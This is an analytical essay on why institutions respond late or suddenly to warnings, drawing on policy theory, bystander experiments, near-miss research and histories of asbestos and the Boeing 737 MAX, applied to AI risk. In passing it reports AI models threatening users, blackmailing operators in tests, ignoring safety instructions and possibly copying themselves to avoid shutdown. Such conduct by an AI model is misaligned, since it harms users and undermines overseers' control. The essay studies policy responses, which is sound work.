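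Pooling stable and volatile budget categories could also produce part of the pattern, and this explanation is simpler than thresholds. Suppose that half of all categories are stable, with yearly changes that have a standard deviation of 5%, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 30%. Each half follows a bell curve, with no threshold involved, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.7. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool categories because each one covers too few years to study alone, so their graph probably makes the jumps look somewhat more important than they are.

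Comparisons between institutions are better evidence, because they test whether institutions with more friction make bigger jumps. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) compared 15 datasets, totalling over 305,000 observations, on congressional hearings, news coverage, laws, budgets, elections and share prices. Changes were more extreme where collective decisions were harder to reach. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark as well as in the United States.

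US Social Security, the federal pension system, is a good example. Congress amended it substantially in 1939 and then made only two very minor changes in the next decade. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for reform, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people. Spending on the programme grew by 25% the following year and by 37% the year after.

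If the model is right, a below-threshold problem will lead to speeches and hearings long before it leads to laws, and when a law does come, it will change more than the latest warning seems to justify. The model cannot be used to predict when that will happen. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen compare policy to earthquakes. Geophysicists know the overall pattern of earthquakes well but cannot predict a particular one.

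The budget studies record what governments did but not the warnings they received, and the size of a budget change does not show whether it was wise. A 30% rise could be a panic or a sensible response to a war. More data of the same kind would not remove these limits. The studies therefore support the claim that institutions move in jumps much more strongly than the claim that the jumps are mistakes.

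### Ready solutions and visible accidents

The threshold model leaves open what an institution does once it acts. John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy, addressed this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by dividing policymaking into three streams that run more or less separately. In the problem stream, people draw attention to things that are going wrong. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood.

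Policy changes when someone joins a recognized problem, a proposal and favorable politics during what Kingdon called a policy window. So an official may believe a warning and still do nothing, because nobody has a workable proposal or the political moment is wrong. These windows are often brief, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in a recent book on Kingdon's framework. There is rarely time to design a measure from scratch, so officials are likely to pick an existing one, which may not fit the problem. Watchdogs who want a good response therefore have reason to draft one in advance.

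In Kingdon's account, a window is much easier to identify after a law has passed than before. The account can explain either outcome afterwards, because passage is taken to show that the three streams met and failure that something was missing. To make a prediction, an analyst has to say beforehand which stream is absent.

Policy windows often open after a disaster. Political scientists use the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) write in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that these events can reveal future as well as present harms and can mobilise people to demand change, but that their effects vary between policy areas. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil cleanup law before the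 Exxon Valdez spill. The spill did plainly visible damage, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

The accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results in Congress. Its effects were hard to see, and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. The long halt in reactor building that followed suggests that the accident influenced investors and regulators more than legislators. Counting only new laws would miss this influence.

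Birkland's work is discouraging for anyone who reports a problem before it has hurt people. Neither a worrying test result nor a near miss is a focusing event, because neither involves visible harm. If legislators act in response to harm, a problem that does not yet force action has the best chance of being addressed when something related goes wrong in public and a suitable bill is already waiting.

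The response to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, suggests that institutions do not always need harm to prompt them to act. Over the following year, the US Congress held hearings on AI, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, although AI had done little damage by then. Using a machine that could hold a conversation seems to have changed people's minds.

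### Will societies sleepwalk?

Writers on AI disagree about whether governments will respond in time. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. One of his examples is the year 2000 bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, which programmers fixed before it caused the damage many had predicted. He suggests that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and that people also confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts.

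Readers of Schubert's essay replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. He answered that his claim was about averages, which such cases cannot refute. But his own hand-picked examples cannot establish it either. Another reader pointed out that a proper test would check how a representative sample of past predictions turned out.

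Schubert also listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast or be hard to observe beforehand. Voters may care more about immediate concerns. Countries may be in conflict, or each may hope others will bear the cost of prevention. The problem may also be harder to solve than it first appeared. AI could meet all these conditions, and Schubert mentions human-level AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. His argument is therefore more reassuring about visible harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks, than about a gap in a safety method that only specialists can see.

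He has since argued that an AI incident would alarm people more than an oil spill that did the same damage. People understand oil spills and do not expect them to get worse every year, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and becoming more powerful.

Some people concerned about AI risk became more optimistic in November 2023, just after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Governments were already paying a lot of attention to a technology that had so far caused little harm, and these people expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved. One forecast gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules that included sensible ways of detecting deception by the most powerful models. Their bigger worry was hasty and badly designed regulation, like the 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks even for people who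 weren't infringing copyright.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakens the evidence behind the forecast about 2035 but does not refute it. An executive order is a poor sign of lasting change because the next president can cancel it on his first day. In the terms of the threshold model, Biden's order had not overcome much friction. The forecast also allowed little chance that rules would loosen, although a government that hopes to win a technological race has a motive to loosen them as AI improves.

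### Whether anyone will recognise a warning shot

Many people who are unsure about the dangers of AI say they will take them seriously after a warning shot. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern (2024) objects that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so some people will see the event as proof of a larger danger, while others will see a minor bug that engineers can easily fix.

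Gwern's main example is the threats that Bing Chat made under the name Sydney. The chatbot could not carry them out, so many people found them funny. Microsoft adjusted the system and users got used to its behaviour. Gwern expects early attempts at deception or escape by AI to look just as clumsy, and he expects people to conclude that there is nothing to fear.

Near misses can mislead in the same way. Some people see the close calls of the Cold War as evidence of how near the world came to nuclear war, while others see them as evidence that the safeguards worked, since no war followed. Gwern connects this with the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly take a risk without harm come to regard it as safe. Investigators of major industrial accidents typically find a series of earlier faults that staff had learned to ignore.

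The objection has force, because people have to agree on what an incident shows before they can treat it as a warning of anything larger. But they can reach such agreement. Engineers often agree about what a failed test means because they decided beforehand what would count as failure. Much of the debate about AI lacks such prior agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that much more significant action will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Unless people specify in advance what that evidence would look like, those who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about whether the evidence exists.

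Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that warning signs have already appeared and that humanity has mostly ignored them. For example, AI models tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory tests. But such behavior occurred only some of the time and in artificial settings, so people could always find a reason to dismiss it.

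They also think a disaster could lead to the wrong response. In their view, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could recover from. A disaster that people survive would therefore involve a weaker system, such as one that helped a terrorist make a biological weapon. AI companies could then argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

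Yudkowsky and Soares note that most countries still allowed gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly, after the COVID-19 pandemic. They contrast this with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks as a reason to do so, even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps those who have prepared for it. This is close to Kingdon's view, but the Iraq example is also a warning, because the officials who were ready had prepared a response to a different problem.

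Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how badly people learn from shocks, as their own examples show. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable causes and went on to land six crews on the moon. Investigations of air crashes have made flying extremely safe. They reply that engineers understood rockets and aircraft well enough to find the fault, while nobody can trace an AI model's misbehaviour to its cause in the same way. That difference matters less for restricting a model than for repairing one, since a government can withdraw a product before anyone knows exactly why it failed.

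In a related argument, some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that an incident will warn the public only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next. Otherwise they expect confusion. Suppose that an AI system running hospital equipment kills thousands of patients. The first hospitals affected might blame a power cut or a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. This example assumes a slow investigation, which could be much faster if the AI company kept good records and had to hand them over.

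### What would make a warning work

Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have turned these doubts into a list of eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People then have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result. A suitable policy also has to be available.

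Two cyberattacks illustrate the condition that an event must make an impression. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. The attack was technically sophisticated, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. Disruption to daily life seems to have mattered more than how advanced the attack was.

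A pandemic created with the help of AI would easily make an impression, but people might not blame AI for it. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza, and it would be even harder to prove that a chatbot had helped. Governments might also use AI to develop vaccines and become keener on it as a result. A cyberattack could have a similar effect if it persuaded companies to buy AI defences.

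The list is useful as a set of questions to ask about an incident, but less useful for estimating the chance of a response. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, all of them would be met only about 17% of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to surprise people. They may not all be necessary either, since nuclear regulation was already tightening before Three Mile Island.

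The condition about turning against AI also presupposes what the right response is. After a cyberattack on a water company, better protection for water companies could be timely, proportionate and aimed at the cause, but someone who thinks governments should halt AI development will regard it as a failure to learn. Whether an institution responded well depends on the danger it was warned about, which may not be superintelligence.

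Researchers can also ask people beforehand what would change their minds. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who were worried about AI and sceptics, and looked for findings that would bring their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe closer together. The most important was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise it only to 0.25%.

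Under the cost-loss rule, a tenfold increase in probability justifies measures that cost ten times as much. Sceptics should therefore support much more costly measures after such an increase, although some readers took the 1% figure as a sign that nothing would move them. It is more surprising that a laboratory finding would influence the sceptics more than incidents causing 100,000 deaths. They may have expected such incidents to result from people misusing AI, which would reveal little about whether AI could escape human control. Or they may have expected governments to react strongly to so many deaths and so reduce the remaining danger, as Schubert's argument would suggest.

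If the sceptics were right about what would convince them, the most convincing evidence of AI risk could come from a test that harms nobody. Birkland's research suggests that legislators are more likely to respond to visible damage. A finding could therefore convince experts and still be far from enough to make a parliament act.

### Predictions to check against 2026

Most of these writers did not set dates or say exactly what would prove them wrong. The table turns their views into predictions that the events of 2026 could support or undermine.

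| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Baumgartner | Many hearings and statements but few binding rules, or a sudden large change after a long delay | Binding rules that tighten in small steps as each warning arrives |
| Kingdon | Governments respond with proposals that existed before the trigger | Governments design and adopt new measures after the trigger |
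| Birkland | Visible harm leads to laws, while test results and near misses do not | Test results alone lead to binding laws |
| Schubert | Governments do more about visible dangers than forecasters had expected | Governments do as little as forecasters had expected, or less |
| The optimistic forecast of 2023 | Binding rules become stricter and broader as models improve | Models improve while governments repeal rules or leave them unchanged |
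| Gwern | People read the same incident in opposite ways, and similar incidents later get less attention | An incident brings developers, critics and officials to the same view |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Incidents lead to little action, or to action on something other than superintelligence | An incident leads governments that had not prepared to restrict the most advanced AI |
| Tetlock's sceptics | Their estimates rise about tenfold if evaluators find AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Their estimates stay the same after such a finding |

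A single year cannot decide between all these views, because some outcomes would fit several of them. If governments did almost nothing in 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares could see another failure to respond, while Jones and Baumgartner could say that pressure was still building. A large and sudden law would fit Jones and Baumgartner's view, and possibly Schubert's as well. Steady tightening of the rules would be more informative, since the optimists of 2023 expected it and the threshold model makes it least likely.

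## Experiments on how people react to ambiguous danger

Since the 1960s, psychologists have directly studied how people react to ambiguous signs of danger by staging apparent emergencies and watching whether anyone acts. These experiments are relevant here because budgets and laws provide little evidence of how people in government react to such signs.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone. Others sat with two people who secretly worked for the experimenters and ignored the smoke. The rest sat in groups of three, all of them ordinary participants.

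| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% of participants |
| One participant and two passive confederates | 10% of participants |
| Three participants | 3 of 24 participants, in 3 of 8 groups |

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) gives the last result as 38% of participants, but 38% is the share of groups in which anyone reported the smoke. If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report it as people who were alone (75%), someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The samples were small, with only ten people sitting with passive confederates, so the true rate in that condition could be as high as about 45%, still far below the 75% for people who were alone.

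Latané and Darley thought that people who are unsure whether something is dangerous look to see how others are reacting. Everyone tries to appear calm while looking, so each person sees calm faces and decides that the situation is probably harmless. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Misreading other people's calm cannot explain the results of another of Latané and Darley's experiments, because the participants could not see one another. They heard someone in a different room having what sounded like a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could also hear. Latané and Darley attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will intervene, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *Bystander Effect*. An institution whose members misread each other's calm can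 ask for their views separately before they meet, but if everyone assumes that a colleague is dealing with the problem, it has to make one person responsible.

The smoke experiment also suggests that a group's silence can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is an even chance of smoke in a room, and that nobody reports smoke when there is none. If a person alone in the room says nothing, the chance of smoke falls to 20%, because lone participants stayed silent a quarter of the time. If a group of three says nothing, it falls only to about 38%, because five in eight groups stayed silent. If the three people had judged independently, their silence would have reduced it to under 2%. An official reassured by a committee's lack of concern should therefore ask whether its members reached that view separately.

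Later research supports the general effect but suggests that the smoke experiment is an extreme case. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, which roughly means that if 50% of people help when alone, about 35% help when others are present. The effect of the two passive confederates in the smoke-filled room was about five times as large on the same scale. But most of this research is about helping a victim, and reporting a hazard may be different.

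Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes one of Fischer's own experiments, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone and 6% if someone was sitting with them. When he was large and powerful, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a serious emergency faster and more clearly, so they have less need to look to others. If so, the presence of others will probably discourage action more when a problem is below the threshold, because such problems are ambiguous almost by definition.

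Kinateder and Warren tested how another person's presence affects people's response to a fire alarm. They told 150 participants that the study was about visual attention and had each compare pairs of pictures. Ten minutes later the alarm went off. Some participants were alone, some stood beside a confederate who glanced at the alarm and kept working, and some stood beside a confederate who walked out. Half the participants were in a real laboratory and half were in a virtual copy of it.

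Across the real and virtual laboratories, 26 of 50 people left when they were alone, 9 of 50 when their companion stayed and 38 of 50 when their companion left. The differences were larger in the real laboratory, where the corresponding numbers, calculated from the published odds ratios, were 17, 3 and 23 out of 25. The real-laboratory figures are probably the better guide, because only 20% of people there thought the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 68% in the virtual laboratory.

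Afterwards the participants rated how much risk they had felt. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three conditions and did not help predict who had left. So a companion's behaviour strongly affected what people did but did not clearly affect how dangerous they thought the situation was. This fits embarrassment or conformity better than Latané and Darley's idea that people reinterpret the danger. But the evidence is weak because people gave the ratings after the event and the study was too small to detect modest differences.

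### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky uses the smoke experiment to argue against waiting for a clear sign that advanced AI is near. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people leave the building for an alarm and sit still when they see smoke. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they would be even slower to respond to the alarm.

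Yudkowsky concludes that people are afraid of looking foolish. He argues that an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

He then argues that no event will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI). There will be signs, but people will always be able to dispute them. Even the inventors of a technology often fail to see it coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know less than those inside it, so they are even less likely to see how close the technology is.

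Milestones do not settle whether AGI is near either, because a machine's success may only mean that the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky thinks the main lesson of the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion was that a machine could play chess well using methods that were of little use for anything else. He also does not expect researchers to notice from their own work that AGI is near. Companies pay them to do what is still difficult, so their jobs will feel difficult however good the tools become.

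Yudkowsky also doubts that confident forecasts rest on any real model of progress. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they estimated a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they estimated a 50% chance within 44 years. The first group had just estimated dates for several individual occupations, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, such a large gap suggests that many answers were close to guesses.

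In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that social pressure makes people less cautious, but argues that fire alarms do not remove this pressure even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mainly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise or signalling that someone in authority wants people to leave.

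Kinateder and Warren's results are better evidence for this than the film. In their real laboratory, only 12% of people with a passive companion left when a siren and flashing lights went off in front of them, close to the 10% who reported smoke in 1968. Both people in the room could plainly hear the alarm, but this common knowledge was not enough to make most participants leave.

Grace describes concern that builds gradually rather than starting with a single alarm. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. She thinks societies often respond to risks this way. For example, some scientists worried that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which led the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate. In 1976 the academy backed the theory, and several countries then banned the chemicals. Grace accepts that fear of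 embarrassment slows this process, and she suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

The groups who sat still in the smoke experiment seem to have made a poor decision, even though they were right that there was no fire. Reporting smoke takes only a short walk and a fire can kill everyone in the building, so under the cost-loss rule a very small chance of fire is enough to justify the walk. This reasoning answers her strongest doubts about the experiment, which are that the groups were right to sit still and that people may overreact when they are alone.

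Grace has a better case when she questions whether the participants were hiding fear. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them denied paying much attention to the other people in the room. Grace adds that people find it just as hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation, neither of which involves looking afraid. The experiment may therefore show a general reluctance to stand out.

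Neither argument about AI follows from the smoke experiment. It shows that strangers can keep one another from reacting for a few minutes, which doesn't establish that societies will do so for decades. Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence will stay disputable rests on the history of technology and would be just as strong without the experiment. That claim has held up quite well. He predicted that sceptics would keep objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree about how much it lacks. But he seems to have underestimated how far concern could spread without an alarm, since governments began to respond after ChatGPT's release while the evidence was still in dispute.

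Kinateder and Warren found that more people leave when someone else goes first, which gives Grace some support. But her historical cases, like Schubert's, are hand-picked, and a critic could cite COVID-19 or the Challenger disaster as counterexamples. The cases also don't show whether concern will build faster than the danger grows, which is the question that matters most for AI.

### When a near miss makes people bolder

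People can learn of a danger from a near miss without suffering the harm. But Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to evaluate near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

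Another of their experiments tested whether this affects later choices. All participants saw the same data on how often a piece of equipment failed, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. Its members felt less at risk, even if they did not calculate a lower probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley treat the feeling of risk as separate from the calculated probability.

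Some reassurance can be rational. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of disaster on each mission is either 1% or 20%, with both equally likely, for an average of 10.5%. If the manager learns only that a mission came back safely, the estimate should fall to about 9.5%.

Now suppose that near misses happen twice as often as disasters, so they occur on 2% of missions if the true risk of disaster is 1% and on 40% if it is 20%. A manager who learns that the mission was a near miss should raise the estimated risk to about 19%. Counting the near miss as a success therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

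A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for people with different amounts of experience with such hazards, so expertise does not reliably protect people from this effect.

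A watchdog can use this finding by reporting how close an event came to causing harm as well as how it ended. For example, if a ship loses its engine near rocks and the wind pushes it out to sea, the watchdog should report that the usual wind would have wrecked it. Such reports can also mislead, because a determined writer can describe almost any uneventful event as a narrow escape. The watchdog should therefore explain exactly what prevented the harm.

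That detail matters because Tinsley and colleagues use "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, though people often use the term more widely. When Miller's company stopped one of its AI agents from fetching secrets, its defences worked as intended, which gives the company reason for some confidence in them. It would have no such reason if the agent had failed only because a server was down that day.

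### How policymakers update on evidence

Officials usually learn of a danger from a number in a report. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers read such numbers. They asked people how well they expected a development programme to work, showed them research results and asked again. Policymakers changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when the results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

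A warning is usually bad news, so the first of these habits would weaken its effect. In the earlier example, each independent warning multiplied the odds of a real danger by eight. If an official gives bad news only half its proper weight, each warning multiplies the odds by about 2.8 (the square root of eight). An official who acts only when a danger seems more likely than not would then need five warnings instead of three. One who follows the cost-loss rule would still act on the first, but with very little margin for error, because the probability would be about 2.8% and the threshold is 2%.

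An official's neglect of uncertainty can help or hurt a watchdog. Suppose two evaluators each report that an AI agent ignores a safety instruction in 10% of trials. One ran 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The other ran 2,000, which narrows the range to roughly 9% to 11%. An official who looks only at the 10% will give the small test too much weight and the large one too little. This might help early warnings, which tend to rest on small tests, but the watchdog would then get little credit for the more careful work that officials often demand.

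These habits may not carry over to AI. A disappointing result about an aid programme means that money may do less good than hoped, while a warning about AI may mean that people will get hurt. Officials might well take the AI warning more seriously, but they might also resist it more if accepting it would require expensive action.

### From individuals to institutions

Most of these experiments tested people who had no training for the situation, no duty to act and only a few minutes to decide. An institution can change all three. It can make someone responsible for reporting smoke, so that person doesn't need to check how others react first. It can also write its rules in advance. Grace points out that a dean who requires students to leave when the alarm sounds does not have to look frightened each time. In another filmed experiment she describes, people who had sat through a fire alarm responded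 very quickly when a warden in a vest told them to leave.

A watchdog's job is to report problems, like the person who reports the smoke in the experiments. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the ministers and executives who receive its reports, because they often have no set procedure for responding and can see that their colleagues are not alarmed.

Records of near misses help because an institution can compare the number of near misses with the number of actual failures, as in the calculation about missions. But someone has to record the event as a near miss. The NASA staff in Dillon and Tinsley's study worked for an organisation with excellent records and many specialists, and they still rated a manager who avoided failure by luck much like one who succeeded.

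Working among coworkers could make people more willing to speak up, since Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who were not strangers. It could also make them less willing, because an official who raises a false alarm may be ignored the next time. A participant who wrongly reports a fire in an experiment is only briefly embarrassed and never sees the others again, so laboratory studies may underestimate how often people in institutions stay silent.

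These experiments may also overstate how likely other institutions are to follow one that acts first. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, a person who left the room lost nothing to the person who stayed. An AI company that delays a model because of a warning may lose customers to competitors, which gives them an incentive not to delay their own models. Participants in the experiment had no such incentive to stay.

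## Histories of ignored warnings: asbestos, the Boeing 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank

Official inquiries show how institutions work in a way that laboratory experiments cannot, because investigators can read memos and question the people who received the warnings. Britain banned asbestos a century after the first official warning about it. American regulators left the Boeing 737 MAX in service for more than four months after a fatal crash. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors were still waiting for it to fix 31 problems they had found.

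### Asbestos

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of such histories. It drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Its asbestos chapter covers the longest delay of the three cases in this section. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and within 20 years of the first Canadian mine opening in 1879, manufacturers were using it in more than 100 products.

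In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that her findings appeared in an annual report that circulated widely among politicians and officials. No one acted on the findings, even though they were undisputed.

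The government had a good chance to follow up in 1906, when a committee was deciding which industrial diseases deserved compensation. Montague Murray, a London doctor, told it about a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient had said that the nine other people in his workroom had all died at around age 30. Murray added that he had only the patient's word for this, and that factories were now said to take considerable trouble over dust. The committee left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked whether the nine had died. In the same year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textile mills, also with little effect.

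The danger of asbestos was hard to prove because illness appeared decades after exposure. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took about 40. Doctors who examined sick workers were therefore seeing the effects of past conditions. Factories were gradually becoming less dusty, so managers could always reply that conditions had improved, as Murray had suggested in 1906. In 1965 researchers studying a factory in Rochdale wrote that its special hazards might have been "completely eliminated". Finding out would take another 20 years or more, and by then conditions would have changed again.

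Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Evaluators of frontier AI face a faster version of it. By the time they publish a study of one model, its developer has often released another and can say the findings are out of date.

The victims were also hard to count, because sick workers left or died while healthy ones stayed. Suppose 100 people start work at a factory, 40 of them develop lung disease and 30 of those 40 leave. A doctor who examines the remaining 70 will find 10 cases, a rate of 14% instead of 40%. Deane wrote in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that the only convincing proof would be mortality statistics, which inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect.

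British government inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action on asbestos. Yet by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. The cost-loss rule explains the difference well. An insurer that covered an asbestos worker would have to pay if he fell ill, and refusing him cost it little. British officials would not bear the losses themselves, and they had to justify imposing costs on an industry.

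The first proper health study began in 1928, after several deaths had appeared in the medical literature. Two government inspectors examined 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Among those who had done the work for at least 20 years, 66% had it. These were probably underestimates, since the inspectors saw only current employees. The government introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, a year after the inspectors reported. The kind of evidence Deane had asked for did lead to action, but nobody collected it for three decades.

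The regulations achieved little. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people such as insulation workers, who used asbestos products and often breathed in more dust. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. New rules in 1969 set a limit on dust, but the researcher Julian Peto later told an inquiry that about one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that level. Officials had not considered cancer when they set the limit.

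By then the evidence on cancer was strong. In 1953 Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory, had asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. In the United States a manufacturer refused to let the researcher Irving Selikoff see its records, so he used trade union records. Of the 392 workers he examined who had at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis.

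Industry cartels also worked to slow the spread of substitutes. Turner Brothers' profits reached almost £9 million in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease, so the company had little financial reason to act.

No single event triggered the ban. Medical studies prompted some of the earlier rules, but television seems to have had more influence in the 1980s. A 1982 documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after working at an asbestos plant for only a few months. Doll was among those who criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, but the government responded to it by carrying out the recommendations of a 1979 official inquiry. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The government tightened the rules several more times before its ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999.

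In the mid-1990s officials estimated that asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. It is harder to estimate how many of them an earlier response would have saved. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Although a campaign group commissioned the study, 1965 is a reasonable starting date because most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

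Deane's warning in 1898 justified a survey of asbestos workers and better ventilation. By that standard, the government was about 30 years late in studying the problem, and it took even longer to enforce any remedy. A ban in 1898 would be a much less reasonable standard, because it would have cost far more. Asbestos prevented fires, and good substitutes for most uses became available only by the 1970s.

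### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to pitch up when it was already flying at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, assumed in its guidance that pilots would react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737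 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

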